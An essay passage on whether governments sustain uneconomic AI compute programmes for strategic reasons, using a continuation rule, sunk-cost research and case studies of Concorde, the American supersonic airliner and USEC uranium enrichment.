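# Whether states keep uneconomic AI compute programmes running for strategic reasons

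## What it means to keep an uneconomic programme for strategic reasons

Governments sometimes keep funding a technology long after it is clear that customers will not pay for it. They have done so with airliners, uranium enrichment plants, rockets, reactors and supercomputers, and the question now is whether they will do the same with the computing power used for artificial intelligence. Officials who defend such spending usually call it strategic, meaning that the country needs the capability even if the programme loses money. That is often true, but a government may also carry on because a minister cannot admit a mistake or because it needs votes in the region where the factory stands, and it rarely discloses such motives.

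An AI compute programme consists of the chips, data centres, power and staff that a state funds, owns, guarantees or directs to train or run AI models. This computing is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, chips used to analyse hospital scans can also analyse satellite photographs. A state can therefore nearly always give a defence reason for a programme, whether or not defence influenced the decision.

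A programme is uneconomic when the revenue it can expect does not cover the costs still ahead of it. Money already spent is left out of the comparison, and economists call it a sunk cost if it cannot be recovered. Stopping also has an exit cost, which includes penalties paid to contractors, lost skills, lost jobs and political damage. Some programmes also earn hard currency, which is money accepted in international trade, such as dollars. A state with a weak currency must earn or borrow it. A government short of dollars may value a dollar of export revenue well above the official exchange rate, so a programme that looks uneconomic in the domestic accounts can still be worth running for its foreign sales.

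Whether AI compute is uneconomic at all is an open question, and the answer differs by country and by year.

### Building, operating and replacing

A state decides whether to build a facility, then whether to keep operating it, and, once the hardware has aged, whether to replace it. Arguments about white elephants often treat these as one decision, though the right answer can differ for each.

Suppose a data centre costs 1,000 to build and then stands idle because it has no customers. Later, customers offer a total of 90 a year to use it. Power, staff and repairs would cost 60 a year, and the chips have five years of life left, so running the data centre would earn a surplus of 150 over those five years. That will never repay the 1,000, so building it was a mistake. But running it is still the right commercial decision, because it would earn nothing if it stayed closed, and no strategic explanation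 is needed. After five years the chips wear out. If replacements cost 700 and would again earn a surplus of 150, a commercial owner would let the data centre close.

An owner who keeps running the chips gives up their resale price, which is a real cost of continuing. If the chips would sell today for 200, only 800 of the original 1,000 is sunk, and running the hall for a surplus of 150 is worse than selling them.

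Of the three decisions, the decision to replace hardware is the best evidence of a government's motives. A state may have built because it honestly believed customers would come, and it may keep the system running because the running costs are low. But if it buys a second generation of hardware knowing that the first never paid for itself, it must have some other reason. An unfinished project falls under the decision to build, which the state makes again with every instalment, with less left to pay each time if the estimates hold.

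### The continuation rule

To decide sensibly, a state has to compare what lies ahead if it carries on with what lies ahead if it stops. It should continue if

R + V + X > C + D

R is the programme's future revenue. V is its strategic value, meaning the amount the state would pay to have the capability under its own control, apart from any revenue. X is the exit cost, which is on the left because the state avoids it by continuing. C is the remaining cost, which excludes past spending. D is the harm the state expects the programme to cause, to the extent that the state counts it. Each amount is an expected value, weighted by probability and discounted for delay.

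A programme might have R = 150, X = 0 and C = 400, in millions of dollars. On revenue alone, the state stops because 150 is less than 400. But if officials think that, without the programme, there is a 5% chance that foreigners will deny the country the capability, and they estimate the resulting loss at 8,000, then V = 0.05 × 8,000 = 400. The left side becomes 550, so the state continues. An expected harm of D = 80 raises the right side to 480, and the state still continues. At D = 200, the right side is 600 and the state stops. The decision changes at D = 150.

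The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can check. If it is 3% instead of 5%, V falls to 240 and the left side to 390, and the state stops the programme even if it harms no one. Two competent officials could easily differ by that much. V is also smaller than the phrase "strategic value" tends to suggest, because it includes only the part of the danger that the programme removes. A state whose data centres run on imported chips might cut its risk of denial from 5% to 2%, which is worth 240 rather than 400. If a stockpile or a contract with an ally would give the same protection for 100, no sensible government would pay more than 100 for the programme on strategic grounds.

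A similar mistake is possible with exit cost. If the state must eventually dismantle a plant, continuing to run it only delays that cost, so X should include no more than the saving from the delay.

As for D, a government chooses how much of the harm to count, and it may well leave out harm that falls abroad. There is some evidence that people do give weight to harm to others when they decide whether to persist. In one of three experiments by Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, past investment had a weaker pull on participants when continuing would hurt other people. That is a long way from a cabinet decision. It does suggest that demands to close a programme because it is dangerous work differently from complaints that it is expensive: the former raise D, while the latter are about R and C. (Where two rival states fear each other's programmes,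 V also depends on what the other one does.)

Under this rule, a state keeps an uneconomic programme for strategic reasons if it continues when V is counted but would stop if V were left out. Had X been 300 in the example, the state would have continued even with no strategic value, since 450 exceeds 400. It would not have been keeping the programme for strategic reasons, even if its ministers had cited security.

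### When past spending is evidence

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that it is rational in a broad range of situations to let past spending influence a decision, although textbooks treat doing so as a fallacy. The paper's reasons are that past spending can carry information, that the decision-maker may have a reputation to protect, and that money and time may be limited.

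The argument from information concerns projects whose final cost nobody knows. An earlier version of the paper, which the online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes at length, bases the argument on the hazard, the chance that the next instalment completes the project. The amount already spent is uninformative to the sponsor only if that chance stays exactly constant. According to the paper, a larger past investment usually implies that success is nearer.

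It can also imply the opposite. Suppose engineers know that a reactor will cost 2,000. Once they have spent 1,000, only half the cost remains, so the case for finishing is stronger. Now suppose they think the reactor is equally likely to cost 1,000 or 3,000, which also averages 2,000. If they spend 1,000 and the reactor still does not work, they learn that it will cost 3,000 in total. The remaining 2,000 is as much as they expected to pay at the start.

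In that earlier version, McAfee and colleagues add that a large loss may show that results vary more than the sponsor had thought, and that wide variation makes it more valuable to keep the chance of a good result open, provided the sponsor can still stop later. A sponsor with little time left to recover the cost of trying something new also has more reason to stay with the old project. The argument from reputation applies to states too, since a government that abandons one joint project may struggle to find partners for the next.

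All of this is compatible with the continuation rule, because information changes the estimates of R and C, and damage to a reputation belongs in X. An official who says that the country has come too far to stop may be correctly reporting that the remaining cost is small, or may be committing the sunk-cost fallacy. Asking for the remaining cost is the way to find out which.

### Rival explanations

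The sunk-cost error is continuing an activity because of money already spent, when its expected future costs and benefits favour stopping. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, is the standard example, and some writers call the error the Concorde fallacy. In the classic 1985 experiment, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer sold theatre season tickets at three randomly selected prices, and buyers who had paid less went to fewer plays. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) uses this result as a starting point for its own theory.

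Later experiments have given less support to the sunk cost effect. Garland and Conlon (1998) found that experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students wanted to continue investing when a project was nearly complete, but the amount already spent did not have the usual effect. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, did not find the standard bias in a two-stage investment task either. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, call the effect "empirically elusive" and suspect that this is partly because researchers usually test for it by giving people discounts.

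The best field evidence on sunk costs comes from company takeovers. Buyers who pay more for something usually wanted it more to begin with, so the fact that they hold on to it proves little. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, avoided this problem by studying mergers in which the buyer pays a fixed number of its own shares. If the stock market rises between signature and completion, the deal costs more for reasons unrelated to the company being bought. His sample held 558 acquisitions from 1980 to 2016, according to Knowledge @ Wharton's *How sunk costs affect firms' investment decisions*. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these accidental cost increases lowered the rate at which firms later sold the business by 8 to 9%. As a check, Guenzel looked at mergers with prices fixed in dollars, where market movements did not change the cost, and found no such effect.

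So professionals who handle large sums do make this error in at least one setting. An effect of 8 or 9% could tip a close decision, but it seems unlikely to keep a large public programme running for decades on its own. Guenzel also found that the effect was stronger in firms with ample finance than in firms without it. If the same is true of governments, which is a guess, rich states would be more prone to the error.

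Prestige, which is what a state would pay for others to see that it has a capability, is easily confused with strategic value, which is what it would pay to have that capability under its own control. A supercomputer that tops a world ranking for six months and then stands half empty has provided prestige. Governments plainly care about their standing, but researchers have had trouble measuring the effects of this concern. *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, an experimental study of political and military leaders, notes that decades of work on status and conflict have produced divergent findings and little evidence that one causes the other.

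Jobs and lobbying can keep an uneconomic programme running without any psychological bias. Closing a plant badly hurts a few places, while keeping it open costs each taxpayer very little, so the people who would lose from closure organise and taxpayers do not. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* similarly argues that a loss to the nation need not be a loss to the coalition of politicians and officials who keep a project going. They may look unable to forget past spending but be calculating soundly, since the money is somebody else's. In the continuation rule, these pressures are part of X, and they can be large enough on their own to decide whether a programme continues.

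Contractual lock-in also belongs in X. A state may have signed a treaty with a partner or promised a supplier a minimum volume, and breaking that commitment may cost more than keeping it. This explanation is easier to check than the others because contracts set out their terms and expiry dates.

The last rival explanation is the soft budget constraint, the Hungarian economist János Kornai's term for the position of a firm that expects the state to cover its losses. Kornai had socialist economies in mind, but *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) shows that economists also apply the idea to transitional and market economies, and compares it with other problems of commitment over time. A funder would gain by committing in advance to refuse further money, but no longer gains by refusing once the project is under way. Suppose a project needs 100 this year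 and another 100 next year, and then returns 130. Nobody who knew the full cost would start it, but once the first 100 is spent, another 100 brings in 130, so the funder pays. A manager who foresees this proposes the project anyway and mentions only the first year's cost.

Under the continuation rule, the state is right to go on at the second stage. The soft budget constraint is awkward because each decision to continue can be sound even when the whole series is a waste. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear executive who proposed something like this as a plan. He said the industry should start building before its opponents noticed, because by the time they mounted a challenge there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer treat this reasoning as irrational, since the concrete is a sunk cost. But the executive may have understood the matter better than they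 allow, because once the concrete is poured, the remaining cost of the plant is smaller, and a government that weighs only future costs and benefits has more reason to let it open.

### Telling the explanations apart

All these accounts predict that a state will keep an uneconomic programme going for a while. They differ on what should happen when circumstances change and on what officials should have written down at the start.

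| Explanation | When the strategic reason ends | When the government changes | What officials wrote before the losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Support ends or shrinks | Support lasts as long as the need | A named capability and a named danger |
| Sunk-cost error | Support continues | Support weakens | Commercial forecasts; strategy comes later |
| Prestige | Support continues while others are watching | Depends on the successor's taste | Talk of national standing |
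| Jobs and lobbying | Support continues | Support lasts if the same regions still matter | Employment figures |
| Contractual lock-in | Support lasts until the contract expires | Little effect | The contract itself |
| Soft budget constraint | Support continues while the state can pay | Support lasts unless the successor can credibly refuse | Optimistic forecasts, then rescues |

The most direct test of whether a state kept a programme for strategic reasons is whether support ended when those reasons did. Past cases seldom give a clear result, because strategic reasons tend to fade over years and officials can replace an old reason with a new one. Sometimes the reason and the money disappear in the same crisis, and then the end of support shows only that the state had run out of money.

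One test is whether support survived a change of government. It assumes that people defend their own mistakes more than other people's. In Guenzel's study, the effect of accidental costs was concentrated in the years when the chief executive who had made the purchase was still in office, a pattern Guenzel described to Knowledge @ Wharton as "I throw good money after my own bad money." The effect fell by 30 to 50% after that person left, so at least half of it remained under the successor.

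There are at least two reasons why a successor might honour a predecessor's spending. In *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, Olivola (2018) ran eight experiments with 6,076 participants and found that people also persist because of costs someone else has borne. Baliga and Ely offer a more flattering explanation, in which past spending serves as a memory aid. People in an organisation forget why it began a project but still know what the project cost, and a newcomer can infer from a large sum that somebody once had a good reason. Baliga warned in Quartz against following that inference blindly. Steve Jobs scrapped most of Apple's products when he returned in 1997 because he had clear evidence of what was not working. If a government programme ends with the cabinet that launched it, probably nobody else saw much strategic value in it. Survival is weaker evidence that others do see such value,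 because past spending, lobbies and contracts can also keep a programme going after the cabinet has left.

Did officials put the strategic reason in writing before the losses appeared? The case for asking this comes from Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, who model a person who adjusts what he claims to want until his past choices look right. The person maximises

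(1 − γ) × u + γ × (v − v*)

where u is what he really gets, v is what he gets according to the reason he has adopted, and v* is the most he could have got, by that same reason, had he chosen differently from the start. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about feeling justified.

Their example is Bob, who has paid 100 for a ticket to a basketball game that he values at 180. On the day of the game, driving through a snowstorm would cost him 200. If he stays at home he is down 100. If he goes his payoff is 180 − 200 − 100 = −120, so he ought to stay. But he may persuade himself that he loves basketball and values the game at 300 or more. By that valuation, buying the ticket and driving through the snow were both right, so the second term is zero and his total is (1 − γ) × (−120). This is better than −100 if γ exceeds one sixth, in which case Bob goes to the game. If he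 had bought a financial option with the same payoffs in cash, he could not have justified the larger loss this way, because everyone agrees that losing 120 is worse than losing 100.

Eyster and colleagues' model fits industrial policy well, though they do not discuss it. Strategic value resembles Bob's love of basketball in that it has no market price, and a minister can revise it upwards without contradicting any published figure. Forecast revenue is more like the option, since it can eventually be checked against the accounts. A strategic argument that first appears after the sales forecasts have failed is therefore what one would expect from a minister who is rationalising, perhaps sincerely.

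Even an early document that cites strategic reasons does not prove that they were the real ones. Ministries learn which words win funding, and a sponsor who wants a factory may write "national security" into the first application. Governments also keep some of their real strategic reasons secret, so open files that give only commercial reasons may be incomplete. A document is the strongest evidence when it names a particular danger and accepts, before any losses have appeared, that the programme may never pay for itself.

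## Concorde and the cancelled American supersonic airliner

On 29 November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to design and build a supersonic airliner, sharing the work, costs and proceeds equally. The British cabinet committee that studied the proposal, under the deputy prime minister R. A. Butler, felt that it could not be justified on normal economic grounds. Henry Brooke of the Treasury worried that neither the manufacturers nor the state airline, BOAC, would invest any of their own money. *Concorde* (Owen, 2002) presents the papers recording these doubts alongside the transcript of a 1998 seminar at which former ministers, officials and engineers gave their recollections.

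Butler's report comes close to documenting a strategic motive. Before there were any losses, it acknowledged that the aircraft might not sell, and it warned that if other countries went ahead without Britain, staying out could mean "contracting out of the large passenger aircraft business". But it also counted prestige among the benefits. Sir Peter Baldwin, then in the cabinet secretariat, remembered Butler telling his colleagues that he thought they would go ahead and would regret it. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, then settled the matter by saying he was not going to let de Gaulle do it alone, a decision Baldwin described as taken on national honour.

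### A treaty with no way out

The treaty had no break clause to let either country withdraw. Its scope had also grown quickly. The draft of July 1962 covered only feasibility studies, which the Treasury had capped at £50,000. By early November it covered the design of an aircraft, and by the end of the month, production too.

Owen's witnesses gave different reasons for the missing clause. Christopher Benjamin, private secretary to several aviation ministers, said Peter Thorneycroft, who did most of the negotiating, had told him that nobody could start something so large with the French on the assumption of stopping. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, had heard from colleagues that the British left the clause out because they expected the French to back out. Aubrey Jones, who had suggested a joint aircraft to the French in 1959 as Minister of Supply, said he had grown tired of the Treasury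 cancelling aircraft and thought it might find a joint project harder to cancel.

If Jones's motive was at all common, ministers who wanted the aircraft supported the treaty partly because it would make cancellation expensive for their successors. A successor who then calculated the costs correctly might well decide to continue.

### The attempt to withdraw

The Conservatives reviewed the project in June 1964 and decided that withdrawing was not politically feasible for the moment. Labour won the election that October. Ten days after taking office, it announced, without consulting the French, that it wanted to re-examine the project urgently, and it plainly meant to cancel. Roy Jenkins, the new Minister of Aviation, had argued against this approach, but he was not in the cabinet and had to take the news to Paris.

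According to Jenkins, the French reacted with more sorrow than anger and kept in reserve the threat of suing at the International Court in The Hague. The government's law officers advised that Britain would lose and might have to pay about £200 million in damages. Denza, who did the research behind the figure, explained that Britain would have had to compensate the French for their losses. Britain would still have paid half the bill for an aircraft that earned the French all the credit.

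In 1962 officials estimated that development would cost £150–170 million, of which Britain would pay half, or £75–85 million. Ministers still expected the manufacturers to finance production. Even if the estimate had doubled by 1964, Britain's share of development would have been smaller than the damages. On those figures, continuing made financial sense even without a strategic reason or any attachment to past spending. Jenkins also worried that whenever ministers later refused money for something, their opponents would bring up the £200 million thrown away on breaking the law. In January 1965 the cabinet gave in.

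The French threat to sue may have been weaker than it looked. Jenkins later received high-level hints, which he could not verify, that the French would have let the project die if Britain had held out a little longer. Handel Davies, who had spoken to his French counterpart at the time, was sure that French officials would have sued, though he could not speak for their ministers. If the cabinet had put the chance of losing in court at one half, the expected damages would have been £100 million, and the comparison could have favoured either cancelling or continuing. Jenkins thought that a confidential approach would almost certainly have ended the project quietly, because the French had deep worries about it too and suppressed them only when the British announcement offended them.

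### Rising costs and vanishing customers

Ministers considered cancelling Concorde every three to six months over the next decade, according to Sir Philip Jones, who ran the British side of the project from 1971 to 1973. By 1967 sixteen airlines had reserved 74 delivery positions without committing to buy. Sir George Edwards, the head of the British Aircraft Corporation, called these reservations "phoney orders".

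Meanwhile the aircraft kept getting heavier. Nick Gardner, who was responsible for the official cost estimates, used the wheels to explain the problem. The extra weight required larger wheels, which no longer fitted inside the thin wing, so the designers added a bulge. The bulge increased air resistance, so the aircraft needed more fuel, a stronger structure to carry it, and then even larger wheels. Engineers redesigned the aircraft at least twice. As with the reactor in the earlier example, the main lesson from the money already spent was that the final cost would be higher.

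In 1959, a committee made up essentially of engineers suggested a development cost of £75–95 million. By 1973, the estimate had reached £1,065 million. San José State University attributes about a third of the increase since 1962 to inflation, a fifth to mistakes in the early estimates and a third to additional development work. The two governments eventually spent over £1,700 million, and British taxpayers paid about £880 million of it.

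Peter Champion, an aerodynamicist who had taught himself econometrics, predicted much of this in 1967. He used the history of other aircraft to estimate how far Concorde would overrun on weight, schedule and cost. He predicted a weight of 400,000 lb, and the actual figure was 405,000 lb. His managing director told him to tear up the paper.

Pan American and TWA gave up their reservations in January 1973, and the rest of the market collapsed. By the end of that year even the manufacturers expected to sell only about forty aircraft of the existing design. They asked for another £150 million to develop a quieter version with a longer range, and forecast at least 130 sales. According to Kelsey's *When Missions Fail* (2023), which draws on British government archives, officials from five departments, including the Treasury and the Foreign Office, did not believe the forecast. They recommended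 building only fourteen aircraft for commercial use and spending only what was needed to bring them into service. Michael Heseltine, the Conservative minister for aerospace, wanted to scrap the project outright. *History Suggests Treasury Control is Sometimes for the Best*, also by Kelsey, quotes him calling a production run of sixteen a "masked cancellation".

In July 1974 the Labour prime minister, Harold Wilson, and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to finish only sixteen Concordes. Ken Binning, then the British director-general of the project, said they took fifteen minutes to agree.

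Only the two national airlines took Concorde. British Airways ordered five and Air France four, and the governments later handed over the unsold aircraft, so that each airline had seven. An airline would have paid at most £35 million for a Concorde, and each cost at least double that to build. The Spectator (1979) put British Airways' loss on operating Concorde in the previous year at about £2 million. In 1979 the British government let the airline write off the purchase cost in return for 80% of any future surplus. There was no surplus, and in 1984 the airline ended the arrangement by paying £16.5 million for the spare parts and taking over the support costs.

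Like the data centre in the earlier example, Concorde was worth running once it had been built, and British Airways made an operating profit on it in the years that followed. Jock Lowe, who managed the airline's Concorde business, said that when the airline asked passengers to guess the fare, most guessed too high, so it raised the fare to match their guesses.

### What Henderson's figure measures

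In the best-known judgement on Concorde, David Henderson, who had been chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation, called it and the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a British nuclear power station design, "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". In *Two British Errors*, Henderson (1977) estimated that the pair had cost the country £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or around £33 billion in 2023 prices. Kelsey notes that this was 12 to 13 times what all British universities were then spending on research and development. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* gives Henderson's upper estimate for the reactors as £2.1 billion, which leaves about £2.3 billion for Concorde.

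This is far more than the £880 million that the British taxpayer paid in cash. A cost-benefit analysis of this kind restates each year's spending in the prices of a single year and then adds the return that the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a government spent £100 million in 1965 and prices doubled by 1975. The spending becomes £200 million in 1975 prices. If other public investments would have earned 10% a year, the rate the Treasury used in the 1970s, the cost after ten years is

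200 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ £519 million.

The analyst subtracts the project's earnings from its cost and compares the result with what the country would have done instead. For the reactors, Henderson assumed that Britain would have built American designs. Soft Machines objects that the one American-designed station Britain later built, Sizewell B, cost £2 billion in 1987 prices, compared with the £800 million or so implied by Henderson's figures. This objection applies less to Concorde, because the obvious alternative was to have no supersonic airliner.

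Henderson's total includes all the spending from the beginning, so it shows whether Britain should have started Concorde, but not whether ministers were wrong to continue in 1965 or 1974. Much of the money was gone by then whatever they decided, so anyone who cites the total as proof of the Concorde fallacy is also counting sunk costs.

Henderson blamed the engineers inside government, who he thought monopolised advice to ministers. He also blamed the civil service for restricting the flow of information between departments and keeping its advisers anonymous, so that nobody felt personally responsible for being wrong.

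### Why ministers carried on

The treaty explains the 1965 decision well, but the 1974 decision much less well. Denza told the seminar that by then the lawyers thought Britain could escape the treaty, because the jump in oil prices and the airlines' cancelled reservations together amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. She said politics, prestige and commitment decided the matter. Binning recalled instead that officials had again reviewed the compensation France might claim and still thought a lawsuit highly probable. Denza was closer to the legal advice, but both were speaking 24 years later, before the government had released the papers.

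Relations with Europe were a reason to keep Concorde in some years and an excuse in others. Jenkins did not think they had much influence on the cabinet in 1964. In March 1969 ministers wanted to leave the European Airbus project and feared that scrapping Concorde as well would cast doubt on their commitment to working with European partners. By 1970, though, Foreign Office officials were suggesting that withdrawing from Concorde would have little effect on Britain's negotiations to join the European Economic Community.

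This was one of many things the cabinet did not hear in 1970. Kelsey found that the Ministry of Technology had told its new Conservative minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that cancelling would save around £150 million and might even improve the balance of payments. The ministry also warned him that waiting for the test flights of 1971 would in effect commit the country for good. But Rippon told the cabinet that it was too early to judge, and stressed the foreign currency the aircraft would earn. Officials at the Board of Trade urged their minister, Michael Noble, to argue for cancellation, but he submitted a paper that avoided the question. Kelsey concludes that officials were not deceiving ministers by this time and that, if anything, it was the cabinet that was being misled, by its ministers.

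Rippon's behaviour is the part of the story that looks most like the sunk-cost error. He had been a junior minister at the Ministry of Aviation when the project began, so he may have been defending his own earlier work, like the chief executives in Guenzel's study. He was also strongly pro-European, which would have given him a reason to keep Concorde even if he had never worked on it.

Edward Heath, the prime minister, was unimpressed by both papers. In 1971 he set up a small staff under Lord Rothschild to give the whole cabinet independent advice. Its report on the project that November began, "Concorde is a commercial disaster. It should never have been started." But it treated whether to continue as a separate question, and recommended carrying on for political reasons. The government had just rescued Rolls-Royce, which made the engines, and the negotiations with the Community had reopened.

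Jobs and votes were a steadier influence. In a House of Lords debate in April 1974, one speaker put the number of people in Britain working on Concorde at about 21,000 and pointed out that many of the parts for sixteen aircraft already existed (Hansard, 1974). The remark about parts could be the sunk-cost error or a fair point about how little remained to pay, and it is unclear from the speech which was meant. Before the 1970 election, Barbara Castle, a Labour cabinet minister, had written in her diary that most of her colleagues thought it "politically not on to cancel before the Election", but that they should aim to do so immediately afterwards. Labour lost the election. Kelsey thinks that a re-elected Labour government would probably have cancelled Concorde, and argues that changes of government, usually blamed for cutting long-term projects short, helped this one continue.

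Tony Benn, the minister responsible in 1974, represented a constituency in Bristol, where the British half of the work was concentrated. The test pilot Brian Trubshaw recalled that someone at a mass meeting in the factory handed Benn a note reminding him that his job depended on the workers. Benn also asked Trubshaw to take about fifty shop stewards for a flight, according to the London Review of Books' *Love that bird*. Kelsey credits Benn with saving even the reduced programme despite much cabinet opposition.

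It is less clear how much the wider public wanted Concorde. Kelsey writes that people had been led to see it as a national success and that governments feared a backlash. But Benjamin told the seminar that his office spent an enormous amount of time answering hostile criticism, much of it from environmentalists. If voters did mind wasted money more than future losses, some of the sunk-cost error was theirs, and ministers who feared them were responding rationally to that error.

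There was also a strategic argument for Concorde, that it would preserve Britain's ability to build large aircraft, though nobody claimed a military need for a supersonic airliner. Jenkins warned the cabinet in January 1965 that the British Aircraft Corporation could not survive losing both Concorde and the TSR-2 bomber, and the government cancelled the bomber that April. The argument had some force then, but much less by December 1970, when the cabinet refused to fund the BAC 3-11, a large subsonic airliner. Ministers accepted that the 3-11 would be good for the industry, but they could not afford it alongside Concorde, which was by then crowding out a more promising way to save the industry.

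France may have got more for its money than Britain did. Guy Smith, a former marketing director for Concorde's engines, argued that Concorde equipped French industry to build large airliners and later made Airbus a credible supplier. Henri Perrier, who worked on the French flight tests, thought Britain's decision to stay out of Airbus at the start mattered more.

The evidence that ministers were not committing the sunk-cost fallacy is fairly good for 1974. That June, according to Hansard, the Treasury minister Joel Barnett gave Parliament an estimate of how building sixteen aircraft would affect the balance of payments, compared with cancelling. It would worsen the balance by some £30 million if the airlines bought only the nine they had ordered, and improve it by some £10 million if the other five saleable aircraft were all sold overseas. The estimate covered foreign currency, not the full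 cost to the state, and left out whatever the workers might have produced elsewhere. Even so, the sums are small compared with what the two countries had already spent. A cabinet swayed by past spending would surely have been tempted by the manufacturers' £150 million plan, but this one accepted sixteen aircraft, when planners in the mid-1960s had assumed 150. Kelsey (2023), in *The Retreat from 'High Technology' in Post-War Britain*, treats the decision as an effective cancellation, though the Treasury had argued against even those sixteen.

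### The American airliner

The United States started its own supersonic airliner programme because of Concorde. President Kennedy announced it in June 1963, just after Pan American had taken options on Concorde, and the government later chose Boeing to build the aircraft. The American design was larger than Concorde and was to fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. It had to be built largely of titanium because aluminium cannot withstand the heat at that speed. The federal government paid most of the development costs.

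By March 1971 the American government had spent nearly $1 billion on the airliner, and Boeing had not completed either of its two prototypes. The House of Representatives voted narrowly to end the funding, and on 24 March the Senate did too, by 51 votes to 46, against President Nixon's wishes. The House reversed its vote in May, but by then Boeing had begun to disperse its workforce and estimated that restarting would cost at least $500 million. The Senate again refused to fund the programme.

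Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition, asked why taxpayers should finance a commercial aircraft that private investors would not. Economists as different as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson also opposed the subsidy. Environmental groups campaigned mainly against airport noise and the sonic boom, the pressure wave that reaches the ground all along a supersonic aircraft's route.

The boom was an economic problem too. If airlines could not fly at supersonic speed over land, they could not use the aircraft's speed between New York and Los Angeles, and the market shrank accordingly. (Britain ran into this later, when it wanted to fly Concorde over 25 million people in southern India. The Indian government offered to consider it if Britain would allow supersonic flights over its own territory.)

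The ozone objection came late and probably had little effect on the March vote. That month, James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, told a House subcommittee that the exhaust could thin the ozone layer and cause more skin cancer, but not everyone took him seriously. Harold Johnston did not publish his better-known calculations on nitrogen oxides until that summer. It is harder to tell which of the other objections decided the vote, since three senators changing sides would have reversed the result. The campaign against the sonic boom made the aircraft unpopular, but the objection to its cost seems to have mattered more, since even a senator who did not care about noise could vote against it as a bad use of public money.

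Supporters of the American supersonic airliner warned that American airlines would end up buying Concordes. The warning failed partly because Concorde looked so weak. It had been flying for two years without a firm order from any airline, so there might be no market to lose. America also had far less at stake than Britain. Its manufacturers already dominated the market for subsonic jets, and Kelsey suggests that having just landed men on the moon made it politically easier to drop a bad scheme. Britain kept Concorde going partly because supersonic airliners were one of the few fields in which it led the Americans.

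The United States could also cancel its supersonic airliner more easily than Britain could cancel Concorde, because no treaty bound it to a partner. Congress had to vote on the funding in public, and its members could hear from critics directly, whereas a British minister could keep his officials' objections from the cabinet.

Each programme had helped to sustain the other. Owen notes that competition led airlines to reserve places in the queue for both aircraft, and that Concorde's prospects, always doubtful, worsened after the American project was cancelled. The American government had at times pressed Britain to drop Concorde, and most people assumed that it wanted to help Boeing. Owen suspects that some American officials may instead have wanted Concorde cancelled so that they could cancel their own aircraft.

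## American uranium enrichment after the market failed

Unlike Concorde, uranium enrichment began as a weapons programme. About one atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A modern plant feeds uranium gas into a centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder. The heavier gas moves towards the wall, and the slightly enriched gas near the centre goes on to the next machine in a linked series called a cascade. Most power stations need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while warheads and submarine reactors use about 90%. Enriching uranium to 5% removes about 120 of every 140 atoms, leaving 20, one of which is uranium-235. The plant then has to remove only about 19 more to reach 90%. Anyone who can make fuel for power stations can therefore make weapons material by passing the gas through more machines.

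### A private company with a public customer

From the 1940s the American government enriched uranium in its own plants by gaseous diffusion, an older process that forces a gaseous uranium compound through filters and uses far more electricity than centrifuges. In 1992 it created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) to run the plants, and in 1998 it privatised the company. USEC leased the old plants and sold fuel to power companies and for government use, but its costs were higher than those of foreign competitors with centrifuges. In 1993 the United States produced over 90% of the enriched uranium that its reactors used. By 2008 the figure was 15%, according to *Department of Energy* (October 2014), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

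USEC tried to catch up by building its own centrifuges. It took over a design the Energy Department had begun, for a machine about 40 feet tall, and developed it at Piketon, Ohio, where the department had built halls for over 11,000 of the machines and then abandoned the project. USEC spent $2.5 billion on the work. It also sought a federal guarantee for $2 billion in loans to build the full plant, but never received one. Private lenders had reason to be wary. Taxpayers for Common Sense pointed out in its *USEC Fact Sheet* (2013) that the company's share price had fallen massively since privatisation and that its credit rating had dropped repeatedly.

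The government also helped USEC in other ways. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2015) counted 23 transactions between the department and USEC from 1998 to July 2015, six of them for national security. In the first five years, the department gave USEC enriched uranium to establish the company's commercial value. The total cost is unknown, partly because the department changed its accounting system in 2004 and could not always find earlier figures.

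GAO's *Department of Energy* (May 2014) found that four of the transactions, in 2012 and 2013, provided USEC with operating cash. In one of them, the department transferred leftover depleted uranium to an energy company, which paid USEC to enrich it again. The energy company agreed to sell most of the enriched uranium to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned electricity company whose reactors also make material for warheads. The department expected the deal to supply one reactor for up to 15 years. GAO concluded that the department probably had no legal authority to transfer the uranium. The deal kept USEC in business for a while and built up a stock of enriched uranium for use after USEC failed.

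USEC stopped enriching uranium in May 2013, when it closed its plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and filed for bankruptcy on 5 March 2014. Low prices, weak demand and long delays to the centrifuge had hurt it, according to Power Magazine's *GAO Has Legal Concerns With Uranium Transfers Between DOE and USEC*. The company survived as Centrus. The Energy Department had been paying for research on the Piketon machines since June 2012, and after the bankruptcy it asked Oak Ridge National Laboratory to keep them in working order. A demonstration with 120 machines in 2015 had reliability problems, which Centrus later attributed to one failure-prone part. That September the department said it had the test data it needed and would stop paying.

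For sixteen years USEC could reasonably expect help from the state, much like a firm with a soft budget constraint. The state still let it go bankrupt, despite the $2.5 billion already spent and the jobs in Ohio. But most of that money was the company's, so officials had less of their own past spending to defend than the ministers responsible for Concorde did.

### The tritium argument

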